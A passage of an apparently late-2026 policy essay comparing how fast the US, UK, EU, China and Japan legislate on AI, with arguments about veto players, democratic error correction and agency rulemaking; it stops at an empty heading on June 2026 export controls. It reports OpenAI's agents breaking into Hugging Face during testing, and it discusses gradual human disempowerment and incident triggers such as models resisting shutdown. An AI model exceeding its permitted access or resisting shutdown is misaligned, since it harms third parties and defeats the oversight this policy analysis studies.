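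Democrats need Republican help to enact those plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans even to reach a final vote. Trump can veto what passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. Some Republicans are open to a deal. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for most technology bills, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, and several of the pending bills have sponsors from both parties.

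Democrats have also not agreed among themselves. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final bill should include or whether federal rules should displace state ones. Lawmakers have spent part of the time since the election arguing about committees. Hickenlooper wants a select committee to handle AI in one place, but Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, note that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

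### The United Kingdom's missing bill

Procedure is harder to blame for the delay in Britain. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons rarely loses a vote on its own bills, and there is no separately elected president who could block them. The Labour government had such a majority in July 2024, when it used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to announce that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a month later ministers could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

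*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and lists ten gaps. For instance, the government cannot demand access to a model, companies need not report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examines new models only because developers let it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause training and suspend services. That session would probably begin in 2027, so a bill that took a year to pass would become law about four years after the King's Speech that first promised it.

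UK prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the world had reached a "tipping point" at which AI could start to cause significant harm. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI at a summit in November 2027. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. But 10 Downing Street's announcement of these plans, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes no frontier AI bill. The only bill it promises to pass is a cybersecurity bill that had already been before Parliament for a year.

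### How governments responded to the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face gives a common starting date for comparing how quickly several governments acted. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. So within six weeks of the disclosure, companies and nonprofits had given the public a fairly detailed account.

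In early September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had begun investigating OpenAI over the breach. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into several AI companies. According to Axios, that inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it was not a response to the incident. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress assess future incidents quickly, but a caucus is an informal group and can't compel a company to answer. By early December, Congress had passed no binding rule in response to the attack.

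Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until twenty days after the attack ended. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an attack during internal testing, since the Act largely exempts research on systems that a company has not yet put on the market.

Britain came closest to a binding response, because Parliament was already considering a suitable bill. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of services such as energy and health, on 12 November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*). When an MP proposed amendments on AI in February 2026, a minister asked him to withdraw them, explaining that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and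 should not give one source of risk priority over others (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, debate transcript).

That position lasted eight months. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko sought amendments to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* connects these amendments to the events of July. On 13 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Six days later the government tabled an amendment on AI, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This was 95 days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

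On one reading, the clause is modest. Miller, in *Cyber security*, says it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller has a commercial reason to want broader rules, because he is the chief technology officer of a company that works on AI security. But he also describes an exchange in the Commons that had nothing to do with his business, in which Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would capture, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

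Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read what appears to be the same clause very differently. She thought it would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused. She also objected that ministers had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left about one day for real scrutiny. Parliament probably needed more time than that if informed readers can disagree this much about what a clause does and the minister can't give an example.

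On 1 December the government was still promising to pass the bill, more than a year after introducing it and 138 days after the disclosure. Even after it becomes law, ministers will have to consult industry and write secondary legislation before the new AI powers take full effect.

### Laws that passed in days

Legislatures can move much faster than this. The table counts from each measure's formal introduction or first public draft.

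| Measure | Proposed | Time until enacted | Time until it took legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | 37 months | 45 months (bans); 63 months (Commission enforcement on general-purpose models); 79 and 87 months (high-risk duties) |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | About 8 months | About 8 months (postponement); 12 months (new bans) |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | 11 months | 11 months (criminal offence); 23 months (duty on platforms) |
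| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | November 2025 | Not enacted after 12 months | None yet |
| Japan's AI promotion act | February 2025 | 3 months | Within months, but without fines |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | 3 months | 4 months |
| US bank rescue | September 2008 | 13 days | At once |
| UK Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | 6 days | Mostly at once |
| USA PATRIOT Act | October 2001 | 3 days | Mostly at once |

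Japan shows that a democracy can pass a general AI law in three months without an emergency. But the law mainly directs the government to promote and study AI. Companies are asked to cooperate but face no fines if they do not, so they had little reason to oppose it.

The three emergency laws gave governments a great deal of power or money. The USA PATRIOT Act widened the surveillance powers of American police and intelligence agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The bank rescue authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion during the financial crisis. The Coronavirus Act gave British officials many powers, including the power to postpone elections and to detain people who might be infectious.

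Officials had done much of the drafting in advance. The Justice Department had asked for several of the PATRIOT Act's powers in the 1990s and sent Congress a new draft about a week after the attacks, so the three days in the table leave out a month of negotiation. Treasury staff had written a "break the glass" plan for rescuing banks in April 2008, five months before they needed it. British officials had prepared a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. Legislators in Washington already have several drafts on AI that could serve the same purpose, but the British government has not published one.

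In all three cases the executive also asked for the law. On AI, however, the US president is the main obstacle to new rules. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and Senator Bernie Sanders now wants the government to treat it as a national emergency. But in 2008 members of Congress could see the harm from inaction within hours. When the House voted down the bank rescue on 29 September, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more points than on any previous day. Four days later the House passed a revised bill. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, did no harm that most voters could notice.

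A worse incident might produce the same urgency, and some advocates of regulation seem to be counting on one. This is risky because it assumes that the first AI disaster large enough to make a legislature act will be recoverable. Legislatures would also be writing the rules under the conditions in which they make the most mistakes.

Some of those mistakes were serious. A section of the PATRIOT Act allowed investigators to demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised this. Congress had put expiry dates on 16 of the act's provisions to force itself to review them, but in 2006 it made 14 permanent, and it extended the business records section several times. The Coronavirus Act had problems within weeks. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the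 first 44 cases that police had charged under the act and found that all of them were wrongly charged, mostly because police had used powers over infectious people against people who showed no sign of infection.

The bank rescue has a better record, and it was also the law that Congress insisted on changing. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions. Even in under two weeks, Congress corrected this worst feature of the draft by allowing court review, and it added a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The wording remained broad enough for the Treasury to announce a switch from buying banks' bad loans to buying shares in the banks eleven days after the law passed.

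None of these laws had to define what a safe product is. A legislature could probably pass a law within a week giving a minister the power to halt a dangerous AI system. But deciding which tests a model must pass takes technical work that an emergency does not speed up much, as the delayed standards for the AI Act suggest.

### China's 2023 measures

China is the usual example of a government that keeps pace with AI because it does not have to wait for a parliament. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final rules in July. These took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

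The comparison with the AI Act is not quite fair, because the Chinese measures are agency rules based on existing statutes, including the 2021 data protection law. The regulator also had recent rules to copy, including its own on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which it had finished five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no such law had passed by the end of 2025. China has therefore been slower than the EU on comprehensive legislation.

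The regulator also weakened the rules in response to criticism. The draft would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model could guarantee. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and exempts systems that they do not offer to the public. Chinese companies could argue for these changes during the consultation, but no opposition party or independent court could challenge the requirement that the output reflect "core socialist values".

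A regulator in a democracy also acted this quickly. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023, twelve days before the Chinese regulator published its draft. The authority needed no new law because it relied on the General Data Protection Regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

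## What slow procedure protects, and what governments lack besides speed

A government that can pass AI rules quickly can also pass bad ones quickly. Hearings, second chambers and court review slow lawmaking, but they also catch mistakes and make it harder for the next government to break its predecessor's promises. Even a fast government needs people who know how to test a model, and the power to make companies give them access.

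### What the delay buys

Deliberation collects information that no single official has. A minister who drafts a rule on AI in hospitals probably does not know how nurses deal with false alerts, or which clinics have nobody to keep the required logs. Hearings and written comments reveal some of this kind of information before the rule takes effect, as the 2023 consultation on China's generative AI rules did.

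Voting can pool information too. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101. The gain disappears if everyone relies on the same briefing. This limits the benefit of voting on frontier AI, because much of the evidence comes from a handful of companies.

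Opposition also exposes mistakes that a government would rather hide. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Two members of parliament, one from the opposition and one from a governing party, spent years demanding documents that officials did not want to release. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

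Requiring many people's consent to change a rule can make a government's promise credible. Before the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control of the royal finances, English kings sometimes forced their subjects to lend them money or stopped repaying them, so lenders were wary. In the nine years after the revolution, government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that people lent more because the king could no longer change the terms alone, though a war with France also gave him more reason to borrow. An AI developer deciding whether to build an expensive secure data centre has a similar interest in knowing that the rules will last. President Biden's reporting duty, which needed only one person's consent, lasted about a year.

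### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard account of this trade-off in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, such as a president, a second chamber or a party the governing coalition needs.

Suppose AI rules are scored from 0 (no duties) to 10 (a licence for every model), and the current rules score 2. Each player prefers rules closer to its own ideal. A player whose ideal is 6 will accept anything from 2 to 10, because 10 is as far from 6 as 2 is. A player whose ideal is 4 will accept anything from 2 to 6. If both have to agree, the new rules must fall between 2 and 6. If a third player with an ideal of 3 must also agree, the range narrows to between 2 and 4. A fourth with an ideal of 1 wants weaker rules and blocks every increase, so the rules stay at 2.

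A new veto player never widens the range, but it doesn't always narrow it, since the range depends on how far apart the players are as well as how many there are. In the example, adding someone at 5 would make no difference, because the player at 4 is already harder to satisfy. Similarly, two chambers under the same disciplined party may behave like one.

Even when every player would eventually accept a bill, agreement takes time. If each player independently has a 0.7 probability of approving a bill in any given year, one player takes 1.4 years on average, two take about two years to approve it in the same year, and four take more than four. The same arithmetic applies to repeal, so a law that needed four consents is also likely to survive a passing shift in opinion. Real players influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative.

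But vetoes protect existing law, even if the world changes around it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "policy drift" for cases where a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do. American companies need no permission to release a new model, so every extra veto in Washington protects that freedom. If the law required a licence, the same vetoes would protect that requirement. The case for slowness therefore depends heavily on whether the law already requires permission.

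### Five arguments for democracy

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib defend democracy on a much longer timescale. They argue that democratically governed markets are the best way to manage the far future, including one with transformative AI and space settlements. By democracy they mean the separation of powers as well as elections. They take five standard arguments for democracy and ask whether such a future would undermine the assumptions behind them.

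The first is Condorcet's, and they concede that it will probably get weaker. If technology makes individual predictions very accurate, pooling votes adds less.

Goldstein and Salib are more confident about public goods, which benefit everyone at once, such as roads and scientific discoveries. They rely on selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power and must satisfy a "winning coalition" to do so. An autocrat with $1 billion to spend who depends on 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs ten million voters could give each only $100 from the same sum, so spending it on a public programme worth $300 to every resident is a better way to win them over. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this incentive to fade.

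AI safety testing is a public good in this sense, but voters rarely notice the disasters it prevents. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Selectorate theory predicts that democracies will provide public goods that voters can see, and a good testing programme has few visible results.

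The third argument, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is about commitment. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because the rich can't easily take the vote away. If AI made revolt impossible, the rich might no longer need to make such promises. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents with their own goals might become a new group whom leaders have to satisfy.

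Democracy also lets people with different values live together, through compromise and rights that protect minorities. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more if society comes to include enhanced humans and many kinds of AI. They accept that the rules would need reform, because if every AI system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest options such as capping the AI share of the vote.

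Their remaining argument, error correction, bears most directly on slow legislatures. Voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win.

### Whether there is time to correct

Goldstein and Salib think error correction will become more valuable because governments will be less sure which policies are right, and because without regular changes of power, a very long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for centuries.

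But voters have to notice the harm, replace the people responsible and wait for the new government to change course, all before the harm becomes permanent. The Dutch parents got an apology and compensation, but some had already lost their homes or custody of their children. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold between US presidential elections, so by the time voters judged a government, the technology would be very different from what that government faced when it took office.

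Goldstein and Salib's own historical example has the same problem. They point out that Marx predicted a crisis of capitalism, which liberal democracies avoided by building welfare states. But that correction was slow. In Britain, cotton mills spread from the 1780s, most working men could not vote until 1884, and state pensions began only in 1909. Most of the people harmed in the meantime did not live to see these reforms, although the society survived to improve.

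The argument could be weaker in a faster world, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 20% of major policies today are mistakes and a tenth of those mistakes are irreversible. Democracy can then correct the mistakes in 18% of policies, while 2% do permanent damage. Now suppose AI makes policy so uncertain that 40% of policies are mistakes and 60% of those mistakes are irreversible. Although governments make twice as many mistakes, the share of policies that elections can correct falls slightly, to 16%, and the share that does permanent damage rises to 24%. These percentages are invented, but Goldstein and Salib's conclusion depends on the irreversible share of mistakes staying fairly small, and they do not estimate it.

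Democracies deal well with political errors. Some longtermist writers fear that AI could permanently lock in one set of values. Goldstein and Salib note that this scenario assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution has ever had, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights work against anyone acquiring it. Democracies have no comparable way to deal with physical errors. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and the next government can't recall them. Nor can it recall an engineered virus after release. These risks are a reason to put more effort into checks before release, when the mistake is still avoidable. They aren't a reason to abolish elections, since autocracies can make the same mistakes, with fewer people in a position to object.

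### If the state no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections explain only part of why governments serve their people. States also need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and fight. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

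AI could have a similar effect everywhere. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can tax their profits instead of wages. If they run surveillance and weapons, the government no longer has to worry that police officers or soldiers will refuse an order. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow. Nobody has to plan this, because each state has a reason to automate when its rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that citizens might keep voting while the government loses less and less by ignoring them. They argue that this loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", in which case a later election could not fix it.

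Goldstein and Salib reply that the oil comparison fails. The original theory of "rentier" states covered income from abroad that a few people could collect, and it explicitly excluded wealth produced at home. AI systems in a market economy would have private owners, who could shut down production or refuse to pay. If a single company owned all of them, a majority of voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Norway has great oil wealth, and its government still answers to its voters.

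However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so it shows at most that strong institutions can survive such wealth. And the power to shut down production belongs to the owners. If there are only a few owners, ordinary citizens benefit from that power only through their votes. In that case, the reply assumes that votes still bind the government, which is the point in dispute.

Pensioners are perhaps a better example for Goldstein and Salib. They do little paid work and no military service, but they get large public transfers in nearly every rich democracy because they vote. This suggests that people can have political power without being economically useful. But pensioners live in states that depend on their children and grandchildren, and no democracy has yet had to keep its promises to a population it did not need at all. Whether one would may depend most on who commands the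 police and army, and on whether those forces still contain people who would refuse to help cancel an election.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, slow procedure protects citizens less than it seems to. Vetoes can stop a bill, but ministries and companies can often replace people with AI without new legislation. Citizens could lose much of their leverage while the legislature is still debating whether to protect it.

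### Whether autocracies do better

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a master's student in public policy at Oxford, disagrees with some people's conclusion that autocracies will handle AI better because they can act without debate. Enow imagines the Chinese government deciding on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and running it nationwide by Friday. But the essay offers little evidence that autocracies are faster, and its other main example counts against the claim. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release. A democracy's military can evidently adopt AI fast when its leaders want to.

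Adopting a technology quickly is also different from governing it well. China's health-code apps, which determined who could travel during the pandemic, went into use within weeks in early 2020. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom had wanted to protest about their frozen savings. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. The app worked technically, but there was no court or independent regulator to stop officials from misusing it.

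Autocracies can also be slow to correct course. China imposed strict lockdowns quickly, then kept them for about a year after the more infectious Omicron variant had made them extremely hard to sustain. It dropped them within weeks in December 2022, when many old people were not sufficiently vaccinated, and outside estimates of the deaths that followed generally exceed one million. Democratic governments also made serious mistakes in the pandemic, but their opponents could criticize them in parliament and in the press.

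Enow contrasts Chinese speed with the EU's AI Act, whose long deliberations produced rules on bias and transparency. The Act is weaker evidence for slow procedure than it looks, because its high-risk duties do not yet apply and nobody can say how well they will work. The better argument is that economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with some autocracies among the fastest-growing countries and others among the worst failures. That variance makes autocracy a bad choice when one terrible result may be permanent.

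### Experts, information and enforcement

Britain's first factory laws had little effect because nobody could enforce them, and passing them faster would not have helped. Parliament restricted child labour in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but mill owners largely ignored both acts. The act of 1833 worked better, mainly because it created four professional inspectors to cover about 3,000 mills.

The American government's AI testing centre has a similar problem. Congress first funded it as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) compares the centre's budget of about $10 million a year with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs.

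The $10 million figure is correct for the regular budget. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which gives the centre "up to $10,000,000", and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites the same figure in a letter to Congress. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount has not changed in three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund.

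The $2.1 billion figure for drugs is too low. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027* budget request lists $2.498 billion for human drugs in 2026 and the equivalent of 6,929 full-time staff. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), only the 2022 figure is close to $2.1 billion. The ratio is therefore about 250 to 1 rather than 210 to 1, or about 170 to 1 with the loan.

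The ratio exaggerates the gap in some ways. The FDA oversees thousands of medicines and the factories that make them, while only a few companies develop frontier models. Fees from drug companies cover $1.8 billion of the $2.5 billion, so taxpayers provide only $685 million. Drug companies pay because they need the FDA's approval, but the testing centre has nothing comparable to charge AI developers for.

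Those fees also show that extra capacity can speed up government without a legislature speeding up its own procedures. Congress introduced them in 1992, when drug reviews were notoriously slow, so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office later found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies also withdrew a slightly larger share of drugs for safety reasons afterwards.

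Other governments spend more on AI testing than the United States, though far less than the FDA spends. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. The two figures roughly agree if Transformer counted the loan, and they imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

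| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10 million, plus a loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's, according to Transformer | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No |
| EU AI Office | No separate figure comparable with the others | More than 125 (2025) | Yes, through the Commission's powers |
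| FDA human drugs programme | $2.5 billion | 6,929 | Yes |

The British and European bodies reported these staff numbers in 2025, and they have probably changed since. The EU figure also overstates how many people examine frontier models. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, only one of its five units dealt with AI safety, and others covered areas such as robotics and innovation policy.

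Pay affects who is willing to do the work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the experts needed to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. Transformer still credited the American centre with some of the best technical staff in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. By late November, Kornbluh was describing Christiano as a member of OpenAI's board.

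The centre's findings also have to reach someone who will act on them. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. The centre seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which rival advisers and cabinet members fought over. The White House had already removed the centre's new director in April, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The American government thus acted quickly against a frontier developer but made little use of the people it employs to understand the risk.

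Administration officials think the remedy is to move the experts closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan, first reported by The Information, to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Supporters told ABC News that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings. Both sides could be right, but outsiders will find it hard to tell while the reports stay secret.

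Congress may provide a little more money. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for the centre in 2027, along with a $547 million cut to its parent agency. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios at the July hearing that the centre really needed closer to $100 million. That would give it slightly more funding than the British institute, but the centre still could not make a company hand over a model, because its testing agreements are voluntary.

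## Faster action within a national democracy

A legislature can decide once what regulation should achieve and who may act, then let an agency write and revise the details as AI changes, without a new statute each time. L in the lag formula then becomes the time the agency takes. If a well-prepared agency revises a rule in six months and AI's task horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows less than threefold in the meantime. But an agency that needs four years is slower than the legislators who passed the AI Act, so delegating to it saves no time.

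### How fast agencies write rules

American agencies often need four years to write a rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, traced sixteen rules at four agencies from the start of work to the final text. The rules took about four years on average, with a range of about one year to nearly fourteen. Officials attributed the differences to the complexity of the subject, changes in their managers' priorities and the number of reviews each rule went through. The auditors picked these rules as case studies, so the average does not describe rulemaking in general.

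Many administrative lawyers believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies can hardly issue rules any more. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2010 with data on all the federal agencies that actively wrote rules between 1983 and 2006. They found that the agencies issued plenty of rules and moved fairly quickly from published proposal to final version. Rules subject to extra procedural requirements were even completed faster, although this association weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. In 2012 the Yackees examined the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when rulemaking acquired many of its present requirements, and again found little sign of a serious or widespread problem.

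The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The Yackees measure time from when an agency publishes a proposal, so they leave out the preparatory work that the auditors counted. Their data also include routine rules, and the Interior Department issues many of those, such as the annual dates for duck hunting. The law professor Richard Pierce replied that ossification is real for the small number of costly, contested rules. A first rule on frontier models would surely be one of those, but a yearly update to a list of required tests might not be if the statute had already settled who must test, what happens to a model that fails and who pays. Congress can therefore speed up an agency by resolving the most contested questions itself.

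Agencies can also skip the public comment period when they have "good cause", for instance in an emergency. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reason for skipping comment was weak. Federal auditors found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, sometimes because Congress had told them to.

### Deadlines, expiry dates and triggers

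Congress often gives agencies deadlines, and agencies often miss them. The law professors Farber and O'Connell describe how the Food and Drug Administration missed several deadlines under a 2011 food safety law. In April 2013 a judge ordered the agency to propose new ones. Someone can sue when an agency misses a deadline of this kind, but the lawsuit also takes time.

Congress took a stronger approach to hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in stages. Any waste that still had no standard by 8 May 1990 would be banned from landfills. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish, and it signed the last set of standards on the day of the deadline. Kornbluh wants the same device in an AI statute, with default rules that take effect automatically.

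The choice of default decides who benefits from delay. Suppose a law gives an agency six months to write testing standards. If developers may release untested models until the standards are ready, they gain from a missed deadline. If they may release nothing until then, people who want to stop AI gain instead, and an administration that shares their view could leave the standards unwritten. A middle course would require developers to pass an independent evaluator's own tests until the official ones are ready. Developers could still operate, but most would dislike the uncertainty enough to want the standards finished.

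Sunset clauses end a rule unless the legislature renews it. This keeps a hasty law from staying in force only because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have ended its block on some state AI laws after three years unless Congress renewed it. But sunsets can fail to remove temporary rules, and they can also end laws that legislators want to keep. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent. In the autumn of 2025, a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown, although both parties broadly supported it.

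An expiry date matters most for emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. A 1983 Supreme Court decision invalidated such resolutions, so the president can now veto an attempt to end an emergency. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. If a statute instead made an AI shutdown order lapse after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, the president would need a majority in Congress to continue the order, and opponents would no longer need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

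A statute can also tie duties to events instead of a fixed date, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report incidents such as a model resisting shutdown or the theft of its weights. For the most serious incidents, including evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Congress would learn of these incidents sooner but would still have to decide how to respond.

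LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, suggests going further with an "automatability trigger", which would activate the regulation itself once AI had made compliance cheap. In the model text, an export ban on dangerous models would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify those models with error rates of at most 1%, at no more than $10,000 per check. Because the law is passed in advance but takes effect later, it offers something to both people who fear early regulation and people who fear late regulation. LawAI admits that a secretary who opposed the rule could avoid ever making the finding. The trigger also relies on AI becoming good at compliance before it becomes very dangerous, which could easily fail to happen for some risks.

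### Preparing now and regulating later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) turn several of these tools into a general strategy. They think that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks it will bring, and that a government needs years to build the capacity to handle it. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but to spend almost without limit on being able to write good ones later. They argue that when the stakes are this high, even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth its cost.

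Most of their proposals concern information. Developers would send sensitive material, such as safety test results, to a secure federal office, publish the rest and eventually submit to audits. Winter and Bullock say the burden would be small, and point to an abandoned federal rule that would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. An employee who warned that a company was releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills might have no protection, because the release might not break any law. For emergencies, they suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call in.

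They want agencies rather than legislatures to decide which models count as frontier models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold within months, while the legislature would have needed another bill.

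The danger is that governments will wait for better evidence and then fail to act on it. Winter and Bullock partly concede this. They argue that a government that starts building capacity only once the risks are clear will probably miss its chance, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use that figure to argue against blocking state laws too early, but it is an equally strong argument against postponing the heavy rules.

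Suppose a rule written today has a 50% chance of being good, and waiting two years for more evidence would raise that to 80%. If Congress then has only a 50% chance of acting in time, waiting produces a good rule 40% of the time, which is worse than acting now. If an agency already has the authority to write the rule and a 90% chance of doing so in time, waiting produces a good rule 72% of the time. The strategy therefore depends on granting authority early as well as collecting information.

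Winter and Bullock are cautious on that point. They want "appropriately flexible authorities", but they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn them against its opponents. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. This is a serious reason, but a president who wants to stop a model and has no statute written for the purpose will look for an old one that can be stretched to fit. The administration did so less than two months after they published the essay.

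### The export controls of June 2026

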